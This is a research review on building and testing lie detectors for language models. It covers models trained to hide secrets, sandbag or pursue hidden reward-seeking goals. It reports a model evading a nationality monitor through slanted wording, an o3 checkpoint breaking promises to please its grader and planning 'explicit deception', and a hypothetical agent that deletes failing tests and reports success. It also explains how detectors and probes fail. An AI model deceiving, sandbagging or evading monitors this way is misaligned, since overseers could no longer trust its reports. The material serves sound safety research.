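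These results make it less likely that training changed what the sky-is-green model believes. The colour of the sky is very basic knowledge, and a few hundred questions and answers are a much weaker way to implant a belief than thousands of varied documents. Slocum and colleagues found that the variety of the documents was one of the main reasons their method worked. A model trained to give false answers about obscure but plausible details is more likely to believe those answers. *Layer of Truth* (2025) supports this with experiments in which continued training on plausible falsehoods could reverse a model's internal preference between a true and a false statement, often abruptly.

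The way the training data presents a falsehood matters too. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues chose 12 recent news events whose true outcome their base model strongly preferred, and trained it on a false outcome for each. They collected the training responses using two kinds of system prompt, which they deleted before training. The "instructed" prompt told the model to answer according to the false outcome and never admit that it was false. The "immersive" prompt described a world in which the false outcome had happened and told the model that it knew this to be true. Both kinds of training produced models that asserted the falsehood.

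To see what the models believed, the researchers compared a truth probe's scores for the true and the false outcome. After immersive training, most models scored the false outcome higher. Instructed training tended to leave more of the original belief in place. The more a model's probe scores still favoured the truth, the more often it gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to the news. For 11 of the 12 events, the instructed version gave such answers more often than the immersive one. This suggests that the probe measured something relevant to the model's behaviour, although the two kinds of training data also differed in wording.

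The instructed version is therefore the better choice for producing a model that lies, since the immersive one may produce a model that believes its false statements. A secret-keeping model needs elements of both approaches. The Gender Secret prompt tells the model that it *knows* the user is female, which resembles the immersive approach, and that its policy is to deny this, which resembles the instructed one.

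Even when researchers know how a model was trained, they still need to check the result. Smith and colleagues note that researchers have to test an implanted belief with the same methods they would use on any other. Slocum and colleagues' mixed results support this.

### Seven families of trained models

Cooney and colleagues looked at how the makers of seven families of open-weight models had checked for belief, and in most cases found little evidence that the models hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about.

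| Family | Evidence of belief from its makers | What could explain the behaviour instead |
|---|---|---|
| Password-locked models | The model does better with the password | It has learned to write like a weaker model |
| Sandbagging models from an auditing game | The model does better with the password | The same |
| AuditBench | The hidden behaviour appears in suitable conversations | The denial is a stock reply |
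| Taboo | The secret word is absent from the training data, but the hints point to it | The model has learned which hints to give without representing a secret |
| Base64 models | The decoded instruction is absent from the training data, but the model follows it | The model has learned to respond to encoded text without any belief that it can decode it |
| Soft-trigger models | The test phrases are absent from the training data | A reflex covers the whole group of related phrases |
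| Gender Secret | Answers fit the trained gender on new prompts that don't ask about it | The belief is weak or appears only in some contexts |

For the two password-based families and AuditBench, the developers checked only that the models behaved as intended. The auditing game's developers said that their models probably don't think of themselves as sandbagging. If a model may be unaware of its hidden behaviour, using its denials as examples of lies is a serious problem. The same uncertainty matters less in auditing, where the aim is to find the behaviour whether or not the model is aware of it.

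The evidence that the Taboo models still believe the truth is stronger than the table suggests. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) recovered the secret word from inside a model whose training data and prompt never contained it. One of their methods was the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into the words they would produce if processing stopped there. A model whose activations contain the word has probably learned more than a list of suitable hints. But it could represent the word without believing "this is my secret word", and a false denial would be a lie only if it contradicted a belief of that kind.

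Cooney and colleagues consider the original Gender Secret model the best supported of the open-weight families, because its makers tested it on prompts where gender mattered but nobody asked about it. They also single out a model outside the seven, the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Marks and colleagues trained to exploit a reward model's biases. It also exploited biases it had not been trained on, as one would expect of a model with a general goal and not just a set of habits.

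### Can the model report on itself?

A model can lie about its hidden behaviour only if it has some knowledge of that behaviour. Five of the seven families include models built on Llama-3.3-70B, and Cooney and colleagues found that this model's answers about itself are unreliable even before fine-tuning. When they asked it yes-or-no questions about hidden goals and behaviours it did not have, it wrongly claimed to have them on 17% to 27% of the questions, across three question sets.

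In the first set, it made 4 false confessions in 22 questions. For example, it said that it had a hidden objective and a goal it was not supposed to disclose to users. In the second set, about sandbagging, it made 3 in 11, including a claim that it was trained to imitate a weaker model on evaluations. The third set was the AuditBench questions discussed earlier. The first two sets are small, so the exact percentages mean little. But Gemma 3 27B and two open-weight models from OpenAI answered all 11 sandbagging questions correctly, so asking such questions doesn't inevitably produce false confessions.

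Fine-tuning did not make Llama's reports about itself more reliable. Cooney and colleagues also questioned a version that other researchers had trained to exploit reward-model biases, in imitation of Marks and colleagues' model. It said that it had a hidden objective but denied having a secret one. It then said yes when asked whether it had a secret objective to take over the world, which it did not have. These answers seem confused, and it is hard to say which of them were lies. When a Llama-based model denies a hidden behaviour, it may be lying, or it may not know about the behaviour.

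### Tests on unfamiliar tasks

Cooney and colleagues built their own models on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B partly to avoid this problem. They filtered the training data for signs of the hidden belief, and they tested two of the designs, Gender Secret and the Maths Sandbagger, on tasks unlike those in the training data. These tasks made the belief relevant without mentioning it. For example, one disguised a maths problem as a hedge-fund interview puzzle to see whether the sandbagger would still recognise it as maths.

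On average, the Gender Secret models built on Qwen 3.5 showed the intended gender in 60% of cases, and those built on Qwen 3.6 in 78%. The researchers did not expect 100%, because a model can often give a good answer without using the user's gender. Earlier models did worse on the same test. The original Gender Secret model, trained to treat the user as a woman, assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. A later model, trained to treat the user as a man, did so 49% of the time.

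A model that writes a neutral reply may still believe that the user is a woman, but one that uses masculine forms in almost a quarter of its answers probably doesn't hold that belief firmly. The female versions are also a better test than the male ones, because a model that uses masculine forms by default would score well on the male versions without believing anything about the user.

The Maths Sandbagger did best, discussing underperformance in its chain of thought on 94% of the unfamiliar maths questions. It had evidently learned something more general than a response to questions that look like maths exercises.

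### Verifying a belief is a form of lie detection

To prove that a model is lying, researchers have to find a belief that its answer conceals, which is what a lie detector is supposed to do. Cooney and colleagues call this a form of circularity, because test sets can include only lies that someone has already detected in some way.

Suppose ten models lie, and six of them reveal what they believe in their chain of thought. Researchers can confirm the lies of those six and put them in a test set. They have to leave out the other four, which they cannot distinguish from models that are sincerely wrong or acting on reflex. The test set will favour any detector that reads the chain of thought, and it will contain nothing like the four models that hide their beliefs best. Smith and colleagues raise a similar concern about labels based on written reasoning. Such labels count a lie as honest if the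 model never states its intention, so they cannot show whether a detector would catch that lie.

Cooney and colleagues partly solve this problem by verifying the belief in the chain of thought and testing most of the detectors on the reply. The reply does not reveal the belief, so its wording does not help a detector that sees only the reply. This is a sensible design, but it may not remove the bias, because a belief explicit enough to appear in written reasoning may also be easier to find in the activations. Cooney and colleagues say that more research is needed on whether lies that one method can verify are generally easier for other methods to detect.

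Other ways of finding out what a model believes can change the belief. Researchers can write the first few words of a reply and let the model finish it, which sometimes bypasses a trained denial. An opening such as "The answer is" probably has little effect on the belief, but one that contains part of the answer may give the model the belief they are looking for. Researchers can also train the model to stop concealing things, but if the training data mentions the secret, the model may learn it from the data.

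### Has the reflex moved into the chain of thought?

Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a further weakness in their method. Their Gender Secret models write that they know the user is female, but they were fine-tuned on reasoning that contained statements of this kind. The statement could itself be a learned habit, acquired in the same way as the denial that follows it. The chain of thought would then look like evidence of a lie but have nothing to do with why the model gave its answer.

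They reply with the tests on unfamiliar tasks. If the models had only memorised some reasoning about gender, it should not help them choose the right verb ending in a new translation. The tests are convincing evidence that the models learned more than a narrow reflex, especially for the models built on Qwen 3.6. The evidence is weaker for the Maths Sandbagger, despite its higher score, because the 94% is based on what the model writes in its chain of thought, which is the part in doubt. A count of deliberate mistakes in its final answers would be better evidence.

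Another limitation is that the translation tasks show what a model believes about the user only while it is translating. Cooney and colleagues' definition of a lie requires the model to know that it is lying as it lies, and the chain of thought is still the main evidence that it knows this during the denial. Researchers could test the belief closer to the lie by asking for a translation immediately after the denial, in the same conversation. Feminine endings there would suggest that the model had believed the user was female all along.

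How much this matters depends partly on what a belief is. Smith and colleagues borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing that belief to it helps to predict what it does. On this view, a "reflex" that guided translations, health advice and everything else that depends on the user's gender would be a belief. The Qwen 3.6 models come fairly close to meeting that standard, and the Qwen 3.5 models are further from it. Cooney and colleagues describe their evidence as probabilistic and accept that some of their labels may be wrong. Most of the denials can reasonably be treated as lies, though any particular one might not be.

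A sign of belief that the training did not target would be better evidence. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) faced a similar problem in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* They trained a model on documents about thousands of false claims so that it would believe any new claim placed inside a special tag in its prompt. On simple questions, the share of answers that treated the new claim as the model's own knowledge rose from 9% before training to 86% after training on 10,000 claims. But the belief was less stable than one implanted by ordinary synthetic document training, and the model gave it up more often when a user pushed back.

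The model sometimes revealed where the claim came from by mentioning the tag, so the researchers rewarded it for using the claim without mentioning the tag, even in its chain of thought. Its scores improved further, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that the improvement is hard to trust because they had trained the model on what they were measuring. The model may have come to believe the claim, or it may only have learned not to mention the source.

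They therefore also used a tool that translates activations from the model's middle layers into words. They counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" came up while the model processed an answer based on the claim. These words came up often in the original model, but in the trained models they were about as rare as when the model was recalling true facts. This suggests that the trained models were not internally treating the claim as false. The same tool could help detect lies in models trained to lie. If "false" came up when a Gender Secret model denied knowing the user's gender, but not when it truthfully said that it didn't know the user's age, that would be evidence that the model was lying as it gave the denial.

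## Does a trained-in falsehood involve intent to deceive?

If a Gender Secret model believes the user is a woman while denying that it knows her gender, its denial is a lie in the belief-relative sense, but the model may still not intend to deceive her. A call-centre worker who reads "all our lines are busy" from a script may likewise know that this is false and not care whether callers believe it. A colleague who says the same thing to get rid of a particular caller does intend to deceive, and will try another excuse if the caller sounds doubtful.

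Intent matters for lie detectors because a model that lies to make its developers believe something can adapt. It can change its story when they become suspicious, or tell new lies that nobody trained it to tell. A model that lies without such a purpose has no reason to do either, so catching it may be a much easier test.

### Levels of deception

Smith and colleagues sort deceptive behaviour into three levels, adapting a scheme that Mitchell and Thompson published in 1986 for animals.

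- **Passive deception.** The deceiver gives off a misleading signal and cannot stop. A stick insect looks like a twig whether or not a bird is watching.
- **Conditioned deception.** The deceiver responds to its circumstances, but out of instinct or habit. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened. The dog that whines at the door may only have learned that whining gets it into the garden.
- **Tactical deception.** The deceiver acts because of the effect on someone else's mind. A poker player bluffs in the expectation that an opponent will fold, and would play differently against someone who expected a bluff. Researchers have also documented sophisticated social deception in primates and in birds of the crow family.

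The original scheme also separates instinct from learned habit. Smith and colleagues merge the two because all of a language model's behaviour comes from some kind of training, so it is unclear what would count as instinct.

They place the model that gives wrong answers to Alice at the conditioned level. They think it is probably producing a trained response and not trying to get Alice to believe anything in particular. This is a weaker claim than calling the answer a reflexive falsehood. The model might use its knowledge that the sky is blue to pick a different colour, and so lie knowingly, without any aim concerning Alice. Evidence that the model still believes the truth, however good, therefore doesn't show that its deception is tactical.

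It can be hard to tell the levels apart even when a model's behaviour looks cunning. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained with reinforcement learning to summarise loan applications. A second copy of the model read each summary and decided on the loan. The reward favoured applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which passed on the information without triggering the penalty. It may have planned this, or it may have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities without being aware of why. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the training was so narrow, but say only further investigation could settle the question.

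### What the training examples leave out

In the Alice model's training data, every input that contains the name "Alice" is paired with a wrong answer. The data doesn't record whether Alice believed the answers, and the training would have been the same if she had believed none of them. A model with an intent to mislead Alice would fit these examples, but so would one that has only learned to answer wrongly when her name appears, which is simpler to learn.

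This reasoning underlies Smith and colleagues' claim that supervised fine-tuning shapes actions and not beliefs. They expect that simple attempts to train a model to lie more will mostly increase low-level deception, and they put password-locked models in that group. They are less sure about models made by prompt distillation. They accept that fine-tuning could lead a model to adopt a deceptive strategy, but would want careful analysis before concluding that a particular model had done so.

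A model trained to lie often admits to lying as soon as someone asks, which is one sign that its lies have no purpose. Concealment training removes this sign by adding more examples of the same kind, which pair an accusation with a denial. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that their models' lies resemble human ones partly because the models stand by them when questioned. This is weak evidence of purpose in the fine-tuned models. GPT-3 stood by every lie only after training on dialogues that included such a defence, so it had probably copied the defence along with the lie.

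The prompted models are better evidence of intent to deceive. GPT-3.5 reaffirmed its lies more than 80% of the time, although the prompt told it only to lie and did not mention follow-up questions. It had not learned to do this from examples the experimenters supplied. But a model told to lie could reasonably interpret the instruction as covering follow-up questions too, in which case it was still following the prompt.

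Prompt distillation gives the model more to learn from because the training responses include reasoning. In the Animal Welfare model built by Cooney and colleagues, the original prompt also gave a motive for hiding the behaviour. A model could learn to act on that motive, or it could learn to write the motive down before a denial it would have produced anyway.

### Belief, desire and action

Smith and colleagues explain what it would mean for a model to have a motive using Dennett's *intentional stance*, which they also use for belief. Taking the intentional stance towards something means predicting what it will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On this view, a desire, like a belief, counts as real if attributing it gives good predictions. People already do this with software. A programmer who says that a coding assistant "thinks" the project uses a different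 package manager, and corrects the prompt accordingly, has made a useful prediction.

The method relies on the connection between what an agent believes, what it wants and what it does. Someone who knows two of these can often work out the third. If a man wants to stay dry and takes an umbrella, he probably believes it will rain. If he believes it will rain but leaves the umbrella at home, he probably doesn't mind getting wet.

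Observers often know only how a language model behaves. At least three combinations of belief and desire would lead a model to tell Alice that the sky is green.

| What the model believes | What it wants | Is "green" a lie? | Does the model intend to deceive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sky is blue | Alice to have a false belief | Yes | Yes |
| The sky is blue | To answer in the way it was trained to | Yes | No |
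| "Green" is the correct answer for Alice | To answer correctly | No | No |

Biologists face the same problem with animals, but they can usually assume that an animal wants to eat, escape, fight or mate. Nobody has a comparable list for language models. One candidate is that a model wants to reduce its training loss, the measure of error that training pushes down. Smith and colleagues compare this to saying that every animal wants to maximise its genetic fitness, which is what evolution selected for but not something animals think about.

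It is also hard to tell what a chatbot believes because it mostly just talks. The best evidence that a person is lying is often something they do, such as selling their own shares while telling everyone else to buy. If a chatbot says "blue" in one conversation and "green" in another, both are only statements, and it isn't obvious which one reflects its real view. Gender Secret's translations help because the model uses its belief to do a task. Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that work as agents, for example by writing and running code, because their actions can contradict what they say.

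There may sometimes be no fact about exactly what someone believes. Smith and colleagues give the example of a person who says they left their keycard at home. Everything the person would say and do may fit several more specific beliefs, such as that it is on the bed, in a cupboard or in a coat pocket. The same could be true of a model's desires. If a model would behave the same way in every situation whether it wanted Alice to be wrong or wanted to tell her something wrong, then on Dennett's view it makes no sense to ask which desire it really has. Some philosophers disagree and hold that a belief is a particular structure inside the agent. They could hope to settle the question by looking at the model's activations, if they knew what a desire to deceive looks like there.

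### The case for leaving intent out

Given these difficulties, many researchers label a statement a lie whenever the model believes it to be false, regardless of intent. They do this partly because knowing falsehoods are much easier to produce and label than strategic deception. There is also a good argument that a detector for knowing falsehoods would be enough. A model that secretly sabotages its work will eventually be asked about it, and unless it confesses or avoids the question, it will have to say something it believes to be false. A detector could catch that statement without identifying the reason for it. Smith and colleagues agree that such a detector could catch strategic deceivers, but they expect it to miss more of them than a detector built for the purpose.

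The argument is weaker when a model can mislead people without saying anything false. Suppose a coding agent deletes the two tests its program fails and then reports that all the tests pass. The report is true, so the detector would not flag it. EleutherAI concluded from the Aletheia's Quest competition that current definitions and benchmarks work best on concrete claims. It warns that deception on long tasks may consist of omissions and slanted reporting, with no clearly false sentence.

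Follow-up questions solve part of this problem. If the user asks the coding agent whether it removed any tests, the agent has to admit it, refuse to answer, or lie. But someone has to think to ask. A broader question, such as "Is there anything about this work that I would want to know?", needs less foresight but gives the model more room for a vague answer.

Labelling by belief can also go wrong if the label covers only one statement. In one MASK scenario, the model worked as an assistant for a church whose staff knew that the building had rodents. When a visitor asked whether the staff were aware of any, the model said yes but made up reassuring details, including that the problem was confined to areas completely separate from the sanctuary. MASK's procedure counted the reply as honest because it checked only the statement that the staff knew about the rodents. Smith and colleagues report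 that many of the benchmark's labels are ambiguous in this way. The belief-relative definition would count the invented details as lies if someone checked them, so the definition isn't at fault.

Leaving intent out is therefore reasonable for question-and-answer tests, where someone can keep asking questions. It is riskier for a monitor that only reads an agent's reports. It also makes a good score less informative, because if every lie in the test set comes from habit, the score is little evidence of how well the detector would do against a model that is trying to evade it.

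### Can training give a model a goal?

Some researchers think that training can give a model an aim as well as a set of responses. Their best example is the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Marks and colleagues described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). It exploits the biases of reward models, including biases it was not trained to exploit. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt it on Llama-3.3-70B in three stages in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

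1. They trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models. According to one, reward models give recipes a higher score if they contain chocolate, even when chocolate is completely out of place.
2. They collected several responses to each prompt and scored them by how many biases they exploited. They then used *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, which trains a model to favour the better response in a pair over the worse one. They left out examples involving five of the biases.
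3. They trained the model, again with DPO, not to reveal what it was doing.

After the second stage, the model exploited the five left-out biases more often than before. It had learned about them from the documents but had never been rewarded for acting on them. It seems to have combined a belief that reward models like a certain feature with a desire for a high score. The intentional stance would predict this behavior from an agent with a goal.

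Sheshadri and colleagues got a different result when they replaced DPO with supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring responses alone. The model exploited the practised biases more than it had after the first stage, but the left-out ones less. This fits the view that supervised fine-tuning teaches actions, but they suggest a more ordinary cause. Their filter may have let through some responses that didn't use a left-out bias where it could have applied. Supervised fine-tuning would teach the model to copy those responses, whereas DPO trains it on the contrast between the responses in each pair.

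In a second test, the researchers checked whether the model cares about reward models in particular. They gave it news articles, one of which mentioned a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points, and attributed it either to a reward model or to someone else, such as a mathematician. A model that wants high reward should adopt the preference only when it comes from a reward model. In the original Haiku model, the difference between the two cases grew by 11 percentage points over training. In the Llama version it grew only slightly, and the margins of error largely overlapped. The evidence for a general goal is therefore stronger for the original than for the Llama version, which outside researchers can download.

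A model can have a real goal without having a goal to deceive. One of the supposed biases is that reward models give extremely low scores to any response that admits to flaws in this kind of training. A model pursuing high scores should therefore have kept quiet from the start, but before the third stage it did not. Automated questioning got it to reveal its objective, and in one published conversation it explained the biases behind its odd habits and then mentioned that reward models penalise such admissions. After the third stage, confessions fell to almost zero. The secrecy therefore seems to have come from training the model to be secretive, not from reasoning about how to achieve its goal.

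### Changing what the model believes

If a model lies in order to achieve something, it should stop when lying no longer helps. A researcher can test this by changing what the model believes about its audience or about the payoff. For example, a Gender Secret model could be told that the user has already read its reasoning. The Animal Welfare model is supposed to hide its behaviour so that users won't leave, so researchers could convince it that users who find out always stay. A model that acts on its stated motive would then have no reason to keep denying. If it denies just as often as before, the stated motive probably doesn't explain the denials.

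*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the second kind. The researchers examined whether reinforcement learning had taught a model to pursue whatever is rewarded by its *grader*, the automated process that scores its work. They used checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Nobody had fine-tuned these checkpoints to lie.

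The researchers changed the models' beliefs with synthetic documents rather than stating the new facts in the prompt, because a capable model may disbelieve those facts or recognise the prompt as a test. In one of their prompted experiments, for instance, the model reasoned that it should side with users because the graders would reward that.

One copy of each checkpoint learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. This conflict matters because a model that learned only about the grader's wishes might assume that its developers wanted the same thing and change its behaviour to please them.

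The researchers then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. It could finish the task only by breaking the promise. They ran each condition about 300 times.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward task completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
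| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's dishonesty depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward. A fixed habit of making false promises would have produced similar figures in both columns. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern. The difference was small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one. In one run that the researchers selected as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled both parties' wishes, chose the grader's, and wrote in its chain of thought that its plan was "explicit deception".

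This is much better evidence of purpose than a false answer after a trigger, but it covers only half of what intent to deceive requires. The experiment varied the payoff but not the supervisor. It shows that the model breaks promises as a means to an end, but not that it made the promise in order to be believed. The model may have promised only because the task required it. To find out, researchers would also have to vary the supervisor, for example by telling the model that he can see every tool it uses, and check whether it still makes the promise.

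The results are also uncertain because they come from a single training run and because the documents described situations much like the test. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often than before in both conditions, so Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made both copies more honest by bringing promises to mind. And if a model's behaviour does not change, it may only have failed to recall the documents during the task, which happened often in some settings.

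The method has also produced some evidence about supervised fine-tuning. To check that it worked, Højmark and colleagues built three models from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please one party: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. They collected responses using a system prompt that told the model whom to please. They then removed the instruction, had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing that party appeared as its own goal, and fine-tuned on the result. Cooney and colleagues use a similar technique, prompt distillation, to make models that lie.

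They next taught the models, through documents, that the grader and the user prefer different styles of Python code. When they swapped the preferences, the model trained to please the grader changed its style to follow the grader in a further 81% of cases, compared with 29% for the original gpt-oss-120b. It had learned about the preference only from the documents, so it must have used a new belief to pursue a trained aim. The model trained to please users did less well, and on three of four sets of tasks it slightly favoured the grader when the grader's and user's preferences conflicted.

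So supervised fine-tuning can sometimes produce behaviour that looks goal-directed, at least if the training data spells out the goal. Højmark and colleagues think so little training probably instilled surface patterns rather than deep preferences. Still, the result suggests that the conclusion about the Alice model does not necessarily apply to models such as Animal Welfare, whose training included a reason to deceive. The same kind of test could show whether that reason has any effect.

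### Does dishonesty spread?

Training on falsehoods could also lead to intent if practising one kind of falsehood makes a model dishonest in general. Researchers have found a similar effect, called *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, begins to behave badly on unrelated subjects.

In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect on honesty. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on insecure code, wrong mathematics or bad medical advice, and compared each version with one trained on good examples from the same field. They measured honesty with MASK, a benchmark unlike any of the training data. On the part of MASK that supplies the model with facts, the honesty score was 56.9 after training on correct mathematics and 34.3 after training on wrong mathematics. For medical advice,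 it was 55.1 after good examples and 38.0 after bad ones. Since the comparison models were also fine-tuned, the bad examples seem to have caused the drop.

Other results in the same work are less consistent. Training on wrong mathematics had the opposite effect on another part of MASK. On DeceptionBench, which checks whether a model's final answer contradicts its own reasoning, the model trained on seriously wrong medical advice was deceptive in 34% of cases, compared with 22% for the one trained on good advice. But the model trained on seriously insecure code was deceptive in 27% of cases, the same as Llama before fine-tuning.

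Hu and colleagues also report that a very small share of bad data can make a model less honest. When 1% of an otherwise ordinary training set was bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score fell by a quarter. Llama's fell by only 8%, and its deception rate on DeceptionBench rose and fell without a clear pattern as the share of bad data increased. The rate was lower with 5% bad data than with none, and lower with 50% than with 30%. This looks like a real effect whose size depends a great deal on the model and the test.

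Experiments in 2026 with a larger model, Qwen 2.5 32B, found almost no spread. The researchers asked the model to read 400 blog posts, argue for the most likely gender of each author and give an answer. It was wrong 29% of the time. They trained one copy on the arguments that reached right answers and another on those that reached wrong ones. In a second version, they kept only the correct arguments and reversed the final word for one of the copies, so the two training sets differed only in the answer.

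They then asked the trained models about subjects that the Chinese government censors, where Qwen models often repeat the official line or change the subject. Training reduced how often the models repeated the official line by about 14 percentage points, and the reduction was the same whether the training answers had been true or false. The result also held for Google's Gemma 3 27B.

One objection is that these wrong answers were honest mistakes, so they contained no dishonesty for the model to learn. The researchers therefore selected 34 responses that were persuasive but wrong, and used a probe to check whether the model's activations contained the author's real gender. The probe recovered it 74% of the time. Only training on these responses made the model repeat the official line more often, but the effect was weak and its MASK score did not change. Telling the model during training that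 it was playing a deceiver had no consistent effect.

The two sets of experiments differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement. The models that Hu and colleagues trained were mostly much smaller, and their training data was harmful as well as false. Insecure code and bad medical advice can hurt the person who asked for help, while a wrong guess about a blogger's gender hurts nobody. A model that learns to give dangerous advice may be learning to treat users badly, which would include lying to them. This explanation doesn't work as well for wrong mathematics, which isn't obviously dangerous but still lowered honesty on one part of MASK.

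Whether the model knows that its training answers are false may matter too. Only the responses that contradicted what the probe found made the larger model more dishonest. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues likewise found that models that had kept more of their original belief misbehaved more on unrelated subjects. The evidence is thin, because 34 responses is a very small sample and a probe can be wrong about what a model knows. But if the pattern holds, the best test cases, models trained to lie that still believe the truth, are also the most likely to become dishonest about other things.

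Neither set of experiments shows that training on falsehoods creates an intention to deceive. A lower score on MASK means a model contradicts itself more often under pressure, which it could do out of habit or because it has become more willing to play along with the scenario. The results still matter for testing lie detectors, because the honest answers in such a test often come from the same model as the lies, on the assumption that it is dishonest only where its makers intended. If dishonesty spreads, some of those answers may also be lies. The makers of a lying model can check for this by measuring its honesty on unrelated subjects before and after training.

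## What do lie detectors measure, and how are they scored?

A lie detector scores each statement and flags those above a chosen threshold. The score measures a sign that tends to accompany lying, such as a pattern in the activations or an incriminating line in the chain of thought, but that sign can have other causes. To interpret a detector's results on a model trained to lie, readers need to know which sign it measures and how its makers set the threshold.

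Cooney and colleagues ran four detectors on their trained models. A fifth approach is to ask a model to judge its own statement.

| Detector | What it reads | What it learned from | When it flags a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation probe | Activations across the whole answer | Identical statements under honest and deceptive system prompts | The average score is above the threshold |
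| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations at the "yes" or "no" that answers "did you lie?" | Prompted lies and honest answers, each with that follow-up question | The score at that word is above the threshold |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | Answers to 50 yes-or-no questions | Prompted lies and honest answers, each with those 50 questions | The estimated probability of a lie is above the threshold |
| Chain-of-thought judge | The transcript, including the reasoning | No examples, only written instructions | The judge's grade is 8 or more out of 10 |
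| Self-classification | The model's own conversation | No examples, only a question | The model says it lied, or gives a high score |

For the first three detectors, Cooney and colleagues set the threshold so that each detector flags 1% of the answers in Alpaca, a public dataset of ordinary requests and answers. Nearly all of those answers should be honest, so this is meant to keep false alarms to about 1%. They also trained these detectors separately for every model, including each fine-tuned one.

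### The contrastive activation probe

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) describes this probe, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) explains how to train it.

1. Take a simple factual statement and present it as the model's own answer under two system prompts. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, the other a deceptive person.
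2. Ignore the end of the statement. If it stops at "The blue whale is the", nothing yet shows whether the claim will be true.
3. Record the model's activations at one layer for the remaining tokens, which are words or word fragments.
4. Fit a logistic regression, a standard method for separating two groups, to predict from the activations which prompt the model received.

The regression produces a list of weights, *w*, and a constant, *b*. If *hᵢ* is the list of activations at token *i*, an answer of *n* tokens gets this score:

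score = (1/n) × Σᵢ (w · hᵢ + b)

The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. A token scores highly if its activations resemble those that the deceptive prompt produced. Cooney and colleagues leave the chain of thought out of the average. Because the score is an average, a short lie can have little effect on the score of a long answer. Ten false words among 200 honest ones make up only about 5% of the words being averaged.

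The two halves of each training pair contain the same words, so the probe can't learn to recognise false sentences. It learns the effect of the system prompt, which may include more than an intention to deceive. Natarajan and colleagues found that the standard version flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. In another case, an airline executive asked the model, which was playing a Boeing spokesperson, whether the company had known about software problems with the 737 MAX. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may flag true answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

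They also trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, layers, training facts and tokens. The choice of prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and none of the other three explained more than 3%. They conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than particular content. The false alarms on fiction suggest that a probe responds more broadly to whatever differs between its pair of prompts, including whether the model is pretending.

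### The Did-You-Lie probe

Cooney and colleagues designed this probe. After the statement they want to check, they ask the model whether it lied in its last message and tell it to answer only yes or no. The probe reads the activations at the token that gives the answer. If a reasoning model produces reasoning before it answers, the probe doesn't use those tokens.

For the training data, the researchers asked models which country a famous city is in. The system prompt told the model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then stand by the lie. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under neutral wording, and discarded cases where an honest model claimed to have lied.

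Honest models and stubborn liars both answer "no" in this data, so the probe has to distinguish an honest "no" from a lying one. A "yes" is easier to classify because only liars give that answer once false confessions are removed, so the probe may treat any confession as a sign of lying. That could cause false alarms on a model such as Llama-3.3-70B, which sometimes confesses to behaviour it doesn't have. The probe could also respond to an instruction to deceive, since every lie in its training data followed one.

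The researchers tried asking whether the answer was "honest" or "truthful" instead. Both wordings did slightly worse overall but better on some models.

### The unrelated-questions classifier

Pacchiardi and colleagues suspected that a model that has just lied would answer later questions differently, even questions unrelated to the lie. They wrote 48 yes-or-no questions. Half are about lying, such as "Is it ever wrong to lie?", 10 are factual, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia, and 14 have no clear answer, including some in an invented language. Cooney and colleagues ran a version with 50 questions. The experimenters ask each question directly after the suspected lie, then reset the conversation before asking the next, so that the answers don't influence one another.

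The simplest version records each answer as yes or no. A more sensitive one compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the two words:

xⱼ = log P(yes) − log P(no), for question *j*

The classifier multiplies each *xⱼ* by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the model lied. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained theirs on 1,792 answers from GPT-3.5, some of them lies and some honest. Cooney and colleagues used at least 1,000 lies and 1,000 honest answers to science questions for each model.

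In *I don't find the lie detection results that surprising*, JanB (2023), one of the original researchers, explains that much of the signal arises because models that have just lied are more likely to call lying morally acceptable and to admit to the lie. In one dataset, when asked whether its previous statement was accurate, the lying model said yes 73% of the time, compared with 95% for the honest model. The lying model was therefore more than five times as likely to say no (27% against 5%).

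The classifier may therefore measure a general readiness to lie. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that its score correlated strongly (0.84 to 0.96) with how likely the model was to lie in its next answers. It could raise a false alarm if the model had been instructed to lie but had not yet done so. It could also miss a lie if the model was then instructed to be truthful for the rest of the conversation. But the score stayed low when the researchers replaced a truthful model's correct answers with wrong ones, so the classifier was not simply checking facts.

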